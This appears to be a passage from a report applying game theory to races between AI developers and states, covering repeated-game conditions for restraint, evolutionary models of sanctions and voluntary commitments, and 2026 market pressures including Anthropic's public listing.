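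If the possible disaster were bad enough, one might expect everyone to stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two players compete to deploy AGI. In the simplest version, the first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, gets its whole value V. The other player gets nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose D. With π as the probability that the AI is safe, the expected payoffs are:

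- for the player that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other player, −(1 − π)D

The difference between the two payoffs is πV − I. The harm from the disaster, D, cancels out because it affects both players equally. Each player therefore wants to deploy before its rival once V is above I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy an AGI that they expect to make them worse off.

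With π = 0.8 and I = 8, the region grows like this:

| Cost of disaster D | A player wants to deploy before its rival when V is above | Deploying has a positive expected payoff when V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 |

Tan acknowledges that this result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally risky AI anyway. A player that cannot prevent the disaster has no reason to consider its size when deciding whether to go first. Tan's players are already in a race and expect their rival to accelerate, whereas the countries in Abraham and colleagues' game decide whether to enter one. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting preserves the peace, so more destructive weapons discourage a first strike.

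Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that both players get 0 if nobody deploys. Let V = 20 and D = 100, which is inside the suicide region. A player that deploys alone has an expected payoff of −12, and one whose rival deploys alone has an expected payoff of −20. If both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first and has an expected payoff of −16. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Waiting is better if a player thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to wait. If D rises to 1,000, a chance of just over 2% is enough. A larger disaster therefore widens Tan's suicide region, but it also means that the players need less trust in each other to wait.

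Tan makes the same assumption in predicting the effect of "warning shots", limited AI disasters that alert the world to the danger. Tan expects them to do little unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, because learning that D is larger does not affect who wants to go first. But a warning shot could persuade each side that the other is now more likely to wait, and Tan's model cannot represent that effect.

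The disaster also stops cancelling out if one player's AI is safer than the other's. Such a difference can lead both states to pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues, but it can make matters worse in Tan's. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. With D = 100, keeping the rival from deploying is worth 10 to the developer. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy first even if AGI had no other value. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. If every developer believes its own AI is the safest, most of them are wrong, and those that fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry.

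Tan proposes closing the suicide region by either penalizing a player that deploys an unsafe AI or making the winner share the prize. With D = 100, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 60. The players would wait equally long if the penalty were 200, or if the winner had to give the loser about 42% of the prize. The penalty is twice D because it falls on only one player. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe as security, and recommends the penalty mainly for disasters that people would survive. Sharing the prize avoids that problem, but the loser must believe that a winner with overwhelming power would still pay.

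### When safety pays

In these models, safety mainly slows a developer down. But customers avoid products that embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits, so developers have a reason to compete on safety as well as speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies an AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model in a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training reduces such accidents, which lowers the agency's costs and helps it take business from its rivals.

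Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But more competitors do not always produce more safety, because as their number grows, each has smaller sales to protect and less reason to invest. The provider may also invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the businesses. The businesses might all be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee and does not pay for what the others gain.

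Tsoy's model covers accidents such as offensive output and bad advice but leaves out catastrophes, which is the main reason its results differ from those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. When a travel agency's chatbot makes mistakes, the agency suffers and its competitors benefit, whereas a catastrophe hurts the competitors too. Companies that are careful about everyday product safety may therefore be less careful about dangers everyone shares, except where the same work reduces both.

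Gan's model leaves revenue from customers out of the companies' payoffs, so a company loses nothing by moving computing power from serving customers to research. Because real companies would lose sales, the model may exaggerate how much they would speed up research in response to new safety requirements.

All these models also simplify how rivals react to one another. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one company convincingly commits to slower and safer development. In Gan's model, rivals match a slight slowdown only if the prize is large enough compared with what each company would be worth without it. The prize must be more than three times that value with three companies, and more than eight times with four. Otherwise rivals speed up or do not react. A drastic slowdown has more effect. If one of three companies almost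 stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had to follow the same rule, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

In these calculations, the first company makes a commitment it cannot take back, and its rivals adjust to it once. No company can slow down for a while to see whether others follow, then speed up again if they don't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two companies can change speed at any time, and greater danger makes them more likely to slow down.

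## When does repeated play make restraint stable?

In a *repeated game*, the same players meet round after round, see what the others did, and can base each choice on what happened before. A company that can speed up again after slowing down can therefore punish a rival that races, which is impossible in a one-shot game. If a developer races now, its rival may stop showing restraint in later rounds. Whether that prospect deters the developer depends on how much it values the future.

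### The threshold

The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It reflects both the player's impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose a developer values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff today, and thinks there is an even chance that the contest will be over by then. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

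The simplest punishment is *grim trigger*, a strategy in which a player holds back until anyone races, then races forever. If B plays grim trigger with the payoffs in the first table (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), A gets 3 in every round by always holding back. If A races, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because B keeps racing and A can do no better than race too. The table below shows A's total payoffs, with later rounds counting for less, for a patient A and an impatient one.

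| Total after round | δ = 0.8, restraint | δ = 0.8, racing | δ = 0.3, restraint | δ = 0.3, racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 5.80 | 3.90 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 7.32 | 6.44 | 4.17 | 5.39 |
| 4 | 8.86 | 6.95 | 4.25 | 5.42 |
| All rounds | 15.00 | 9.00 | 4.29 | 5.43 |

For the patient developer, restraint overtakes racing in the third round. For the impatient one it never does.

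In general, endless restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), and racing is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Delaying the betrayal doesn't help A, because A faces the same comparison in every round. The threat is also believable, because racing is each developer's best reply once the other races forever. Two developers playing grim trigger are therefore in a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which every threat would be worth carrying out.

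The size of the payoffs now matters as well as their order. If T were 500 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.996. The formula also distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock and the stag hunt. For the deadlock table in the first section, the threshold is 2, which no discount factor can reach, because joint racing doesn't punish players who prefer it to joint restraint. For the stag hunt it is −1, so any discount factor is high enough, because a player who trusts its rival to hold back will do the same without a threat of punishment.

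Much also depends on the length of a round, meaning the time a rival needs to respond. The developer with a δ of 0.45 would race if its rival needed a year to respond. If the rival needed only a month, the same developer would have a δ of about 0.94 per round and would hold back.

### Many equilibria, and racing is one of them

Grim trigger illustrates a far more general result, the *folk theorem*, so named because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published one. According to the theorem, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain many outcomes, including joint restraint. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved this for any outcome that all the players prefer to some equilibrium of the one-shot game. The proof uses the grim trigger punishment, in which everyone returns permanently to the one-shot equilibrium after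 any deviation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff its rivals could force on it. The extension matters in other games but not in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player can always secure P by racing and also gets P in the one-shot equilibrium.

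Some of the many outcomes that repeated play can sustain are odd. Two developers could take turns, with A racing in odd rounds and B in even ones while the other holds back. If either broke the pattern, both would race permanently. With the payoffs above, this pattern is stable once δ reaches 0.25, so it can work for developers too impatient for joint restraint. Patient developers would each average roughly 2.5 per round, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint but much better than the 1 from permanent racing.

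Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If A expects B to race whatever happens, A has nothing to gain by holding back. The folk theorem therefore allows for cooperation but doesn't predict it. Economists who study cartels have met the same problem. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) examined how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. They concede that theory offers little guidance on whether a given industry will settle on a collusive equilibrium, or on which one.

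One can see what is missing by letting each developer choose, once and for all, between grim trigger and always racing. With δ = 0.8, the whole repeated game is then worth:

| | B: grim trigger | B: always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A: grim trigger** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **A: always races** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned the game into a stag hunt. A developer is no longer tempted to betray a rival that will retaliate, but it must still think it likely enough that its rival is playing grim trigger. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, a one-in-seven chance is enough. At 0.6 the chance must be one half, and at 0.5 the developer must be certain. Joint restraint therefore requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, but developers that barely meet this minimum are unlikely to achieve it unless they trust each other almost completely.

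### When everyone knows the last round

All this assumes that no round is known to be the last. Suppose both developers know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds for racing to affect, so both race. In round nine, nothing they do can change what happens in round ten, so both race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and it works for any known number of rounds. By this logic, if Alchian and Williams both knew that the first experiment at RAND would last exactly a hundred plays, they should have defected from the start, even though Nash was right that they were playing one long game.

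People do cooperate in finitely repeated games, and *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) offers an explanation that doesn't require them to be foolish. Suppose B thinks there is a small chance, q, that A can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means holding back in the first round and then copying whatever its rival did in the round before. In fact A is an ordinary calculating player. If A answers B's restraint by racing, both sides will know that they are calculating players, and backward induction will lead them to race in every remaining round. A therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. B also has reason to hold back, because restraint will benefit it round after round if A really is a tit-for-tat player.

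Kreps and colleagues showed that the number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper bound that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and q = 10%, their formula implies that A will answer restraint with restraint as long as more than 62 rounds remain. With q = 1%, the figure is 602. These bounds are loose, and in one of their examples they would expect racing only in the final round. Even so, reputation is much less able to sustain restraint in a game of a few rounds than in one of hundreds, and a developer that expects to release only a handful of models before the contest ends is playing the shorter game.

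Even a slight doubt can be enough to sustain restraint. B may know that A is calculating, but if A is unsure whether B knows, A will keep pretending otherwise and B will cooperate, since both benefit. The kind of doubt matters, though. If B is unsure only about A's payoffs in a single round, and everyone knows that B's are those of a prisoner's dilemma, both race throughout. If each suspects that the other may have the payoffs of a stag hunt, restraint until near the end is one equilibrium, though Kreps and colleagues could not rule out others in which restraint never starts. This last case may be the closest to AI, where the companies' public statements leave outsiders, and probably rivals, unsure which game each company is in.

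Uncertainty about when the game ends can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. The reputation model has some laboratory support. Andreoni and Miller found in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it predicted behaviour well. However, the model still leaves too many equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a theorist can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing which strange type of player people suspect, however small the suspicion.

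### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous. In 1979 he invited scholars to submit computer programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random, using the payoffs in the first table here. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and won. It averaged 504 points per match, compared with the 600 each program would have earned if both had shown restraint in every round. After publishing the results, Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs and matches of unannounced length, and tit-for-tat won again.

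Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat succeeds because it is nice (it never races first), retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other side returns to restraint, and is easy to understand. It never outscores its opponent in a match, but it wins tournaments by scoring well against most opponents while other programs do badly against each other. It therefore suits a developer that cares about its own results, but not one that only wants to be ahead.

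Later work has weakened the claim. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reused the scores from the first tournament but divided the programs into three groups whose winners met in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and another program won 30%. In the original format, two programs that were not nice had largely determined the ranking of the eight nice ones. This weakens the case for tit-for-tat much more than it weakens Axelrod's advice, since the eight nice programs still took 99.7% of the wins.

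Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the tournament's surviving code to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. But the other entries favoured it, because many entrants had read about the first tournament and written programs that cooperated well with tit-for-tat. When they reversed 1% of the programs' moves, tit-for-tat fell behind. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never won.

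A single mistake can disrupt restraint between two tit-for-tat players. Suppose both are holding back and A races by accident. In the next round, B copies A and races, while A copies B's earlier restraint and holds back. They keep taking turns racing until another accident interrupts this, and each averages a payoff of about 2.5 per round instead of 3. A more generous strategy, which sometimes doesn't retaliate, ends the cycle. AI developers watch each other through rumours and product launches, so they could easily mistake a rival's restraint for racing or the reverse.

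Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found that none did well in all of them. The successful strategies were still nice, at least in long games without mistakes, and answered racing with racing. But they were generous when mistakes were common, they were often complicated, and they did best when they cooperated about as often as the other players did on average. Because what works depends on who else is playing, a developer with four or five rivals it knows well would learn more from studying them than from a tournament against dozens of unfamiliar strategies.

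### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

Tit-for-tat has another defect, which the tournaments could not expose because programs follow their instructions even when another move would score better. Suppose B has just raced once and will return to tit-for-tat. If A retaliates, the two fall into the alternating pattern, and A gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If A forgives, it gets 3 in every round. With these payoffs, A does better by forgiving whenever δ is above two thirds. But the threat of tit-for-tat deters a single act of racing only if δ is at least two thirds. Players patient enough to be deterred by the threat would therefore do better not to carry it out, except when δ is exactly two thirds and the two choices are worth the same.

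Grim trigger passes that test because neither player wants to abandon the punishment alone, but both may want to abandon it together. After one offence, two developers with δ = 0.8 face endless joint racing, worth 5 to each, when joint restraint would be worth 15 to each. If the offender proposes returning to restraint, the other developer therefore has reason to agree. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) thought it inconsistent to suppose that players who believe cooperation is possible would give it up forever because one of them once cheated. But if developers can count on being forgiven, the threat of endless racing won't deter them from cheating.

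In the prisoner's dilemma they also found a way out, which is to punish the offender in a way that benefits the victim. After A races, A must hold back for a while as B races, and then both return to restraint. B has no reason to forgive early, because it is getting its favourite outcome. With δ = 0.8 and the usual payoffs, a single round of this penance is enough:

- Racing once and then doing penance is worth 14.6 to A, and never racing is worth 15.
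- When the time comes, doing penance is worth 12 to A. Refusing, and so having to do it a round later, is worth 10.6.
- Punishing is worth 17 to B, and forgiving is worth 15.

Farrell and Maskin concluded that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that both prefer to joint racing, even if they can renegotiate. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) later found an error in the proof of the general theorem behind this result and fixed it by making the theorem's conditions slightly stricter.

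An AI developer would find this kind of penance hard to accept. After pulling ahead, it would have to stand still while its rival caught up or passed it, and trust the rival to stop afterwards. Governments would find it even harder if they thought the lead had military value. The alternative is for everyone to race, which exposes the rival to the same dangers that made it want restraint. A developer that knows this may doubt that its rival will retaliate at all.

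### More rivals

With three or more developers, retaliation by racing also hits those that kept their word. The standard way to see how numbers affect cooperation comes from the study of cartels. Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same cost and keep the price high, sharing a total profit of π equally. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole of π for one round, after which a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. In the notation used here, T = π, R = π/n and P = 0, so the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) becomes

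δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Least discount factor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Ivaldi and colleagues explain that each extra firm makes cheating more attractive, because a firm with a smaller share of the profit has less to lose from a price war and more to take from the others. A larger group also finds it harder to reach a common understanding. The firm with the smallest share is the most likely to cheat. If two firms split a market 80 to 20, the smaller one needs a δ of at least 0.8, the same as each firm would need in a market of five equal firms. The prospect of newcomers also weakens any punishment, because a firm that expects them to erode its profits anyway has less to lose.

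The cartel model is only an analogy for AI. Firms in a cartel divide a fixed profit, but if restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, each developer gets the full reduction in risk, whether there are two or five. If T, R and P stayed at 5, 3 and 1 however many developers there were, the threshold would stay at 0.5. An AI developer that races also does not take all its rivals' customers overnight, because their products differ and customers take time to switch. But it might gain a lead that no later punishment could undo, whereas a cheat in the cartel model starts the next round level with everyone else. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 are therefore not estimates for two or five AI companies. Laggards and newcomers probably do cause the same trouble in AI, because they have little to lose if restraint breaks down.

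### The conditions

For the threat of future racing to keep developers restrained, the theory requires that:

- every developer prefers joint restraint to joint racing, since patience is no help in a deadlock;
- there is no last round that everyone can see coming, or else enough doubt about the rivals' types to make a reputation worth keeping;
- the future matters enough to each developer, including the least patient, to outweigh one round of racing alone;
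- nobody can win so much in that one round that the others can no longer punish it;
- rivals find out about racing soon, and seldom mistake restraint for racing;
- the punishment costs the offender more than it gained, and the others would still rather carry it out than forgive;
- the arrangement includes everyone who is able to race, and newcomers cannot easily upset it;
- the developers expect one another to respond in this way, because permanent racing remains an equilibrium even when all the other conditions hold.

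## What if one winner can end the game?

If a developer could win the whole contest in the round in which it raced, its rivals could not retaliate, so companies that have competed for years might act as if they were meeting only once. Splitting the discount factor δ into its two parts, impatience and the chance that the contest continues, helps show how likely such a win must be before restraint breaks down.

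### What patience means for a company or a government

A company's impatience can be measured roughly by the return its investors demand. If they want 10% a year, a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents today and a dollar next quarter is worth about 98 cents. The chance of continuing depends on everything that could prevent another round, such as someone reaching AGI or the company going bankrupt or selling itself to a rival. For a government, it also depends on the chance of staying in office. States outlast their governments, but a leader who cares mainly about the current term will be less patient than one who cares about the country's long-term future.

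Suppose that developers decide once a quarter whether to race and face the payoffs in the first table, for which grim trigger works when δ is at least 0.5. At a discount rate of 10% a year, discounting multiplies the next quarter's payoff by 0.976. If the race has a chance h of ending in any quarter, then δ = 0.976(1 − h), and grim trigger still sustains restraint unless h is above about 49%. At that level, the race would have a 93% chance of ending within a year.

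Impatience hardly affects the result. Investors who demanded a 50% annual return would lower the limit only from 49% to 45%. Elections don't matter much by themselves either. A government that cares only about its time in office, and has an even chance of losing power every four years, still has a δ of about 0.93 per quarter. (A president who cannot run again is different, because everyone knows when the last round will be.) If rivals can respond within a quarter, ordinary short-termism is a poor explanation for racing.

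### A prize at the end

This sum is reassuring only because the payoffs in it stop when the race ends. But AI developers expect the end of the race to bring the biggest payoff.

Suppose that when the race ends, the winner gets a prize V and the loser gets nothing. Developers moving at the same pace have equal chances, but one that races alone has a 70% chance of winning. In each quarter this adds 0.5hV to R and P, and 0.7hV to T. The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) becomes

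δ ≥ (2 + 0.2hV)/(4 + 0.2hV).

A higher h now both lowers δ and raises the δ that restraint requires. With no prize, restraint holds as long as h is below 49%. That limit falls to 22% with a prize of 100, equal to about eight years of payoffs from joint restraint at 3 a quarter, and to 8% with a prize of 1,000.

Abraham and colleagues added this kind of prize to a repeated version of their model. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, including the shared loss c if either is racing. If it doesn't, they receive smaller interim payoffs from ordinary progress in AI: C each if both hold back, D each if both race, and F for a country that races alone. The model has no separate discount factor, so p takes the place of δ.

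Take A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10 as before, with C = 3, D = 2 and F = 4, and let p be 0.5. If both countries always hold back, each can expect 60 from AGI and 3 from an expected one round of interim payoffs, for a total of 63. If one country races while the other plays grim trigger, there is an even chance that AGI arrives in that round, which is worth 66 to the racing country. Otherwise it gets 4 for that round and then faces joint racing, worth 52, for a total of 56. Racing is therefore worth 61 on average, less than the 63 from holding back, so the country should hold back.

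In general, grim trigger sustains restraint when

c + (C − D)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what the racing country loses by starting a permanent race, through the extra danger and the lower interim payoffs. The right side is what it gains from a one-round head start. With these numbers, the condition holds when p is above about 0.38.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Always holding back | Racing, then joint racing |
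|---|---|---|
| 80% (p = 0.2) | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| 50% (p = 0.5) | 63.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% (p = 0.9) | 87.0 | 71.4 |

In this example, only the threat of retaliation keeps the countries from racing. If each country had to choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrived, racing would be better at every value of p, because a country that races alone gets more whether AGI arrives (66 instead of 60) or doesn't (4 instead of 3).

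A limit of 62% per round is even looser than the 49% above, but only because the prize is modest. If A were 1,000 and nothing else changed, the chance of AGI in each round would have to stay below about 9%. If A were 10,000, it would have to stay below 2.4%, or about 9% a year if a round lasts three months. Many people in the industry think AGI is more likely than that. But a huge prize makes restraint harder to sustain only if the danger does not grow with it. If A, B and c all grew tenfold, the limit would stay at about 62%.

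The model also assumes that racing changes who is likely to reach AGI first but not when AGI arrives, which is odd for a model of countries that speed up. Suppose that the chance of AGI in each round is 50% when both hold back but 80% once anyone races. Racing is then worth 63.7, compared with 63 for restraint, so a threat that deterred racing before no longer does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance might also rise over time as knowledge builds up. If both countries could foresee a date after which p would stay below 0.38, they would expect to race from then on, and restraint could unravel backwards from that date, as it does in a game with a known last round.

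### When copying a rival comes too late

The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model calculate, but Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about developers that only imitate success. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread through a population when they earn more than others. In its model, 100 developers compete in pairs. From time to time, a developer compares itself with another and tends to adopt the other's strategy if that developer has done better. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

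Two developers compete for supremacy in some area of AI, which a careful developer needs W steps to reach. One that races moves s times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but has a probability r of losing everything to a disaster. Each round brings in a small income, which the two divide according to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A developer can always take precautions, always race, or play tit-for-tat.

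In their main example, racing is 1.5 times as fast, the market yields 4 per round and the prize is 10,000. Han and colleagues compare two cases:

- In the *near* case, supremacy is 100 steps away. The prize works out at 100 per step, which dwarfs the income of 4.
- In the *distant* case, it is a million steps away. The prize works out at 0.01 per step, so only the income matters.

When r is 75%, developers that always race make up 81% of the population in the near case and 13% to 20% in the distant case, depending on how often outsiders catch them.

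Tit-for-tat fails in the near case because its first move is careful. The copier takes one step in the first round while its rival takes one and a half. Both then race at the same speed, so the copier stays half a step behind and loses the entire prize, just as it would if it never retaliated. In the distant case the copier also loses the prize, but the prize barely matters. The copier gives up a little income in one round out of several hundred thousand and then denies its rival any further advantage, as in an ordinary repeated game.

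The near case takes only a little algebra if we ignore the small income. Payoffs are measured per step, with the whole prize worth 1 to a careful developer. Two careful developers share the prize, so R = 1/2. A lone racer gets all of it, and sooner, unless disaster strikes, so T = (1 − r)s. Its careful rival gets nothing, so S = 0. Two racers share the prize, so P = (1 − r)s/2. Restraint is better for the pair when R > P, which means r > 1 − 1/s. But restraint spreads by imitation only if it earns more than racing does when the rival is equally likely to do either. That requires R + S > T + P, or r > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

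| Chance that racing ends in disaster | Better for the pair | What spreads | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Racing | Racing | Deadlock |
| 33% to 67% | Restraint | Racing | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Restraint | Racing | Stag hunt |
| Above 78% | Restraint | Restraint | Stag hunt |

Han and colleagues call the two middle rows the dilemma zone and argue that outside rules are useful only there. In the bottom row, developers are careful even without rules. In the top row, rules would prevent racing that benefits developers on average. With more developers in each race, the bottom row disappears, because a single racer is enough to beat everyone who is careful. In the distant case, *To regulate or not* found the opposite dilemma, in which careful strategies spread at some fairly low levels of risk even though developers would earn more if they all took chances.

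These recommendations need some care because "welfare" in the model means the developers' average payoff. In the basic version, a disaster also harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues report the same result for the near case when the developers share the damage, but they still leave out everyone who isn't a developer. If the public could also be harmed, restraint becomes worthwhile at a risk below 33%, and the top row shrinks.

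Imitation is also a strange way to learn about a race that happens once. Developers can copy a strategy that won earlier races for a new drug or a better chatbot, but nobody can compare strategies across a hundred races to AGI. The arithmetic of the half step is a more durable finding because it doesn't depend on imitation. If a head start decides the race, a developer who waits to see a rival racing before responding has already lost.

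### Sanctions, rewards and promises

If tit-for-tat is too slow, developers need a response that affects who wins. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers who can slow down a rival that has just raced, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The sanction also slows the developer that imposes it.

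Such sanctions can work even when they are very inefficient. Suppose a careful developer can bring a racing rival to a complete halt, but only by halting too. Neither ever wins the prize, so racing against such a developer is pointless, and careful behaviour then has the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. In ordinary social dilemmas, punishment helps only when it harms the punisher much less than the offender. A fine equal to one round's income changes nothing in the near case because it is trivial next to the prize, so penalties in a short race have to slow the offender down.

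But strong sanctions that barely slow the developer imposing them also suppress racing when the risk is low and all developers would gain from it. Rewards avoid this problem. A careful developer can help another careful one move faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If racing is 1.5 times as fast, and the help adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the helper's, developers that give such help have the advantage over racers once the risk exceeds 44%, rather than 78% without the help. But the help must add more speed than it takes away, and developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so helpers stay rare. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk and sanctions when people know it is high.

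*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a third version of the model, in which two developers can agree before the race begins that they will be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that signs and then races faces a sanction, but one that refuses to sign may race freely.

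Refusing to sign the agreement gives a developer no head start, because those willing to sign also race against any rival that won't. Unlike tit-for-tat, a promise lets the careful developer learn what its rival intends before the first step, when it can still respond in time. In the simulations, developers that refuse and race prevail when the risk is low, those that sign and punish cheats prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and those that are careful without any agreement prevail when the risk is high. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the sanctions.

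The sanctions are essential because, when punishing hurts the punisher too much relative to its effect, some developers sign, race anyway and survive. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary codes need enforcement by rivals or by an institution, which for a worldwide race would probably have to be international. But their model covers only two developers at a time. With five, if one refused to sign, the four that had signed would all have to give up restraint or let it run ahead.

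### What makes the future look short

The models do not show whether real developers are in a near race or a distant one. Several pressures push developers towards acting as if the race were near.

One is the need for capital. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, ahead of OpenAI. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts had argued that being first could be decisive, because investors might not want two such large offerings at once. If they were right, the two companies would be in a smaller winner-takes-most contest within the larger race, with a deadline only months away, and neither would want to announce a slowdown just before it.

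The full prospectus followed in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read it and put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz also took Anthropic's core plan to be "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and noted that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this has staked most of its future on winning one large prize.

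Restraint can also put off investors and politicians. Anthropic warned in the same filing that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against developing AI responsibly, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for that reason. Customers can also press a developer to be less cautious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards after customers complained about how often its models refused requests, though removing needless refusals doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous.

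Much of this evidence comes from a prospectus, where companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic even warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Other facts in the document suggest that the company is able to wait. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. Its founders will also keep control through a special class of share, so outside shareholders could not easily force them to focus on the next quarter's results. The plan to list also did not stop Anthropic from suggesting, days after the June filing, that the world might benefit from slower development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could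 enforce the agreement (Bloomberg, 2026, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*).

Leading models are also closely matched, and a company can fall behind within a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. Customers had disliked several of its recent models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. When rivals are this close, pausing hurts a developer almost at once, and any benefit comes later. But a betrayed rival can also retaliate quickly, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

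Elections can weaken restraint or strengthen it. A new government may drop its predecessor's promises, so a foreign rival has reason to discount them. But a party that expects to gain votes from caution may be more eager to regulate AI than to race. In June 2026 Axios described Democrats as attentive to growing populist discontent with AI.

The belief that AGI will bring a decisive lead probably matters more than any of these, because it makes the prize seem large and the end seem close. Abraham and colleagues give two examples from 2025. The White House's AI action plan stressed national leadership in AI, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Neither example shows that a lead would be decisive, but developers act on what they believe. Han and colleagues warned in 2019 that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and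 reduce precautions. In their model, such advertising would persuade everyone that they had moved from the distant case to the near one.

### Would a lead last?

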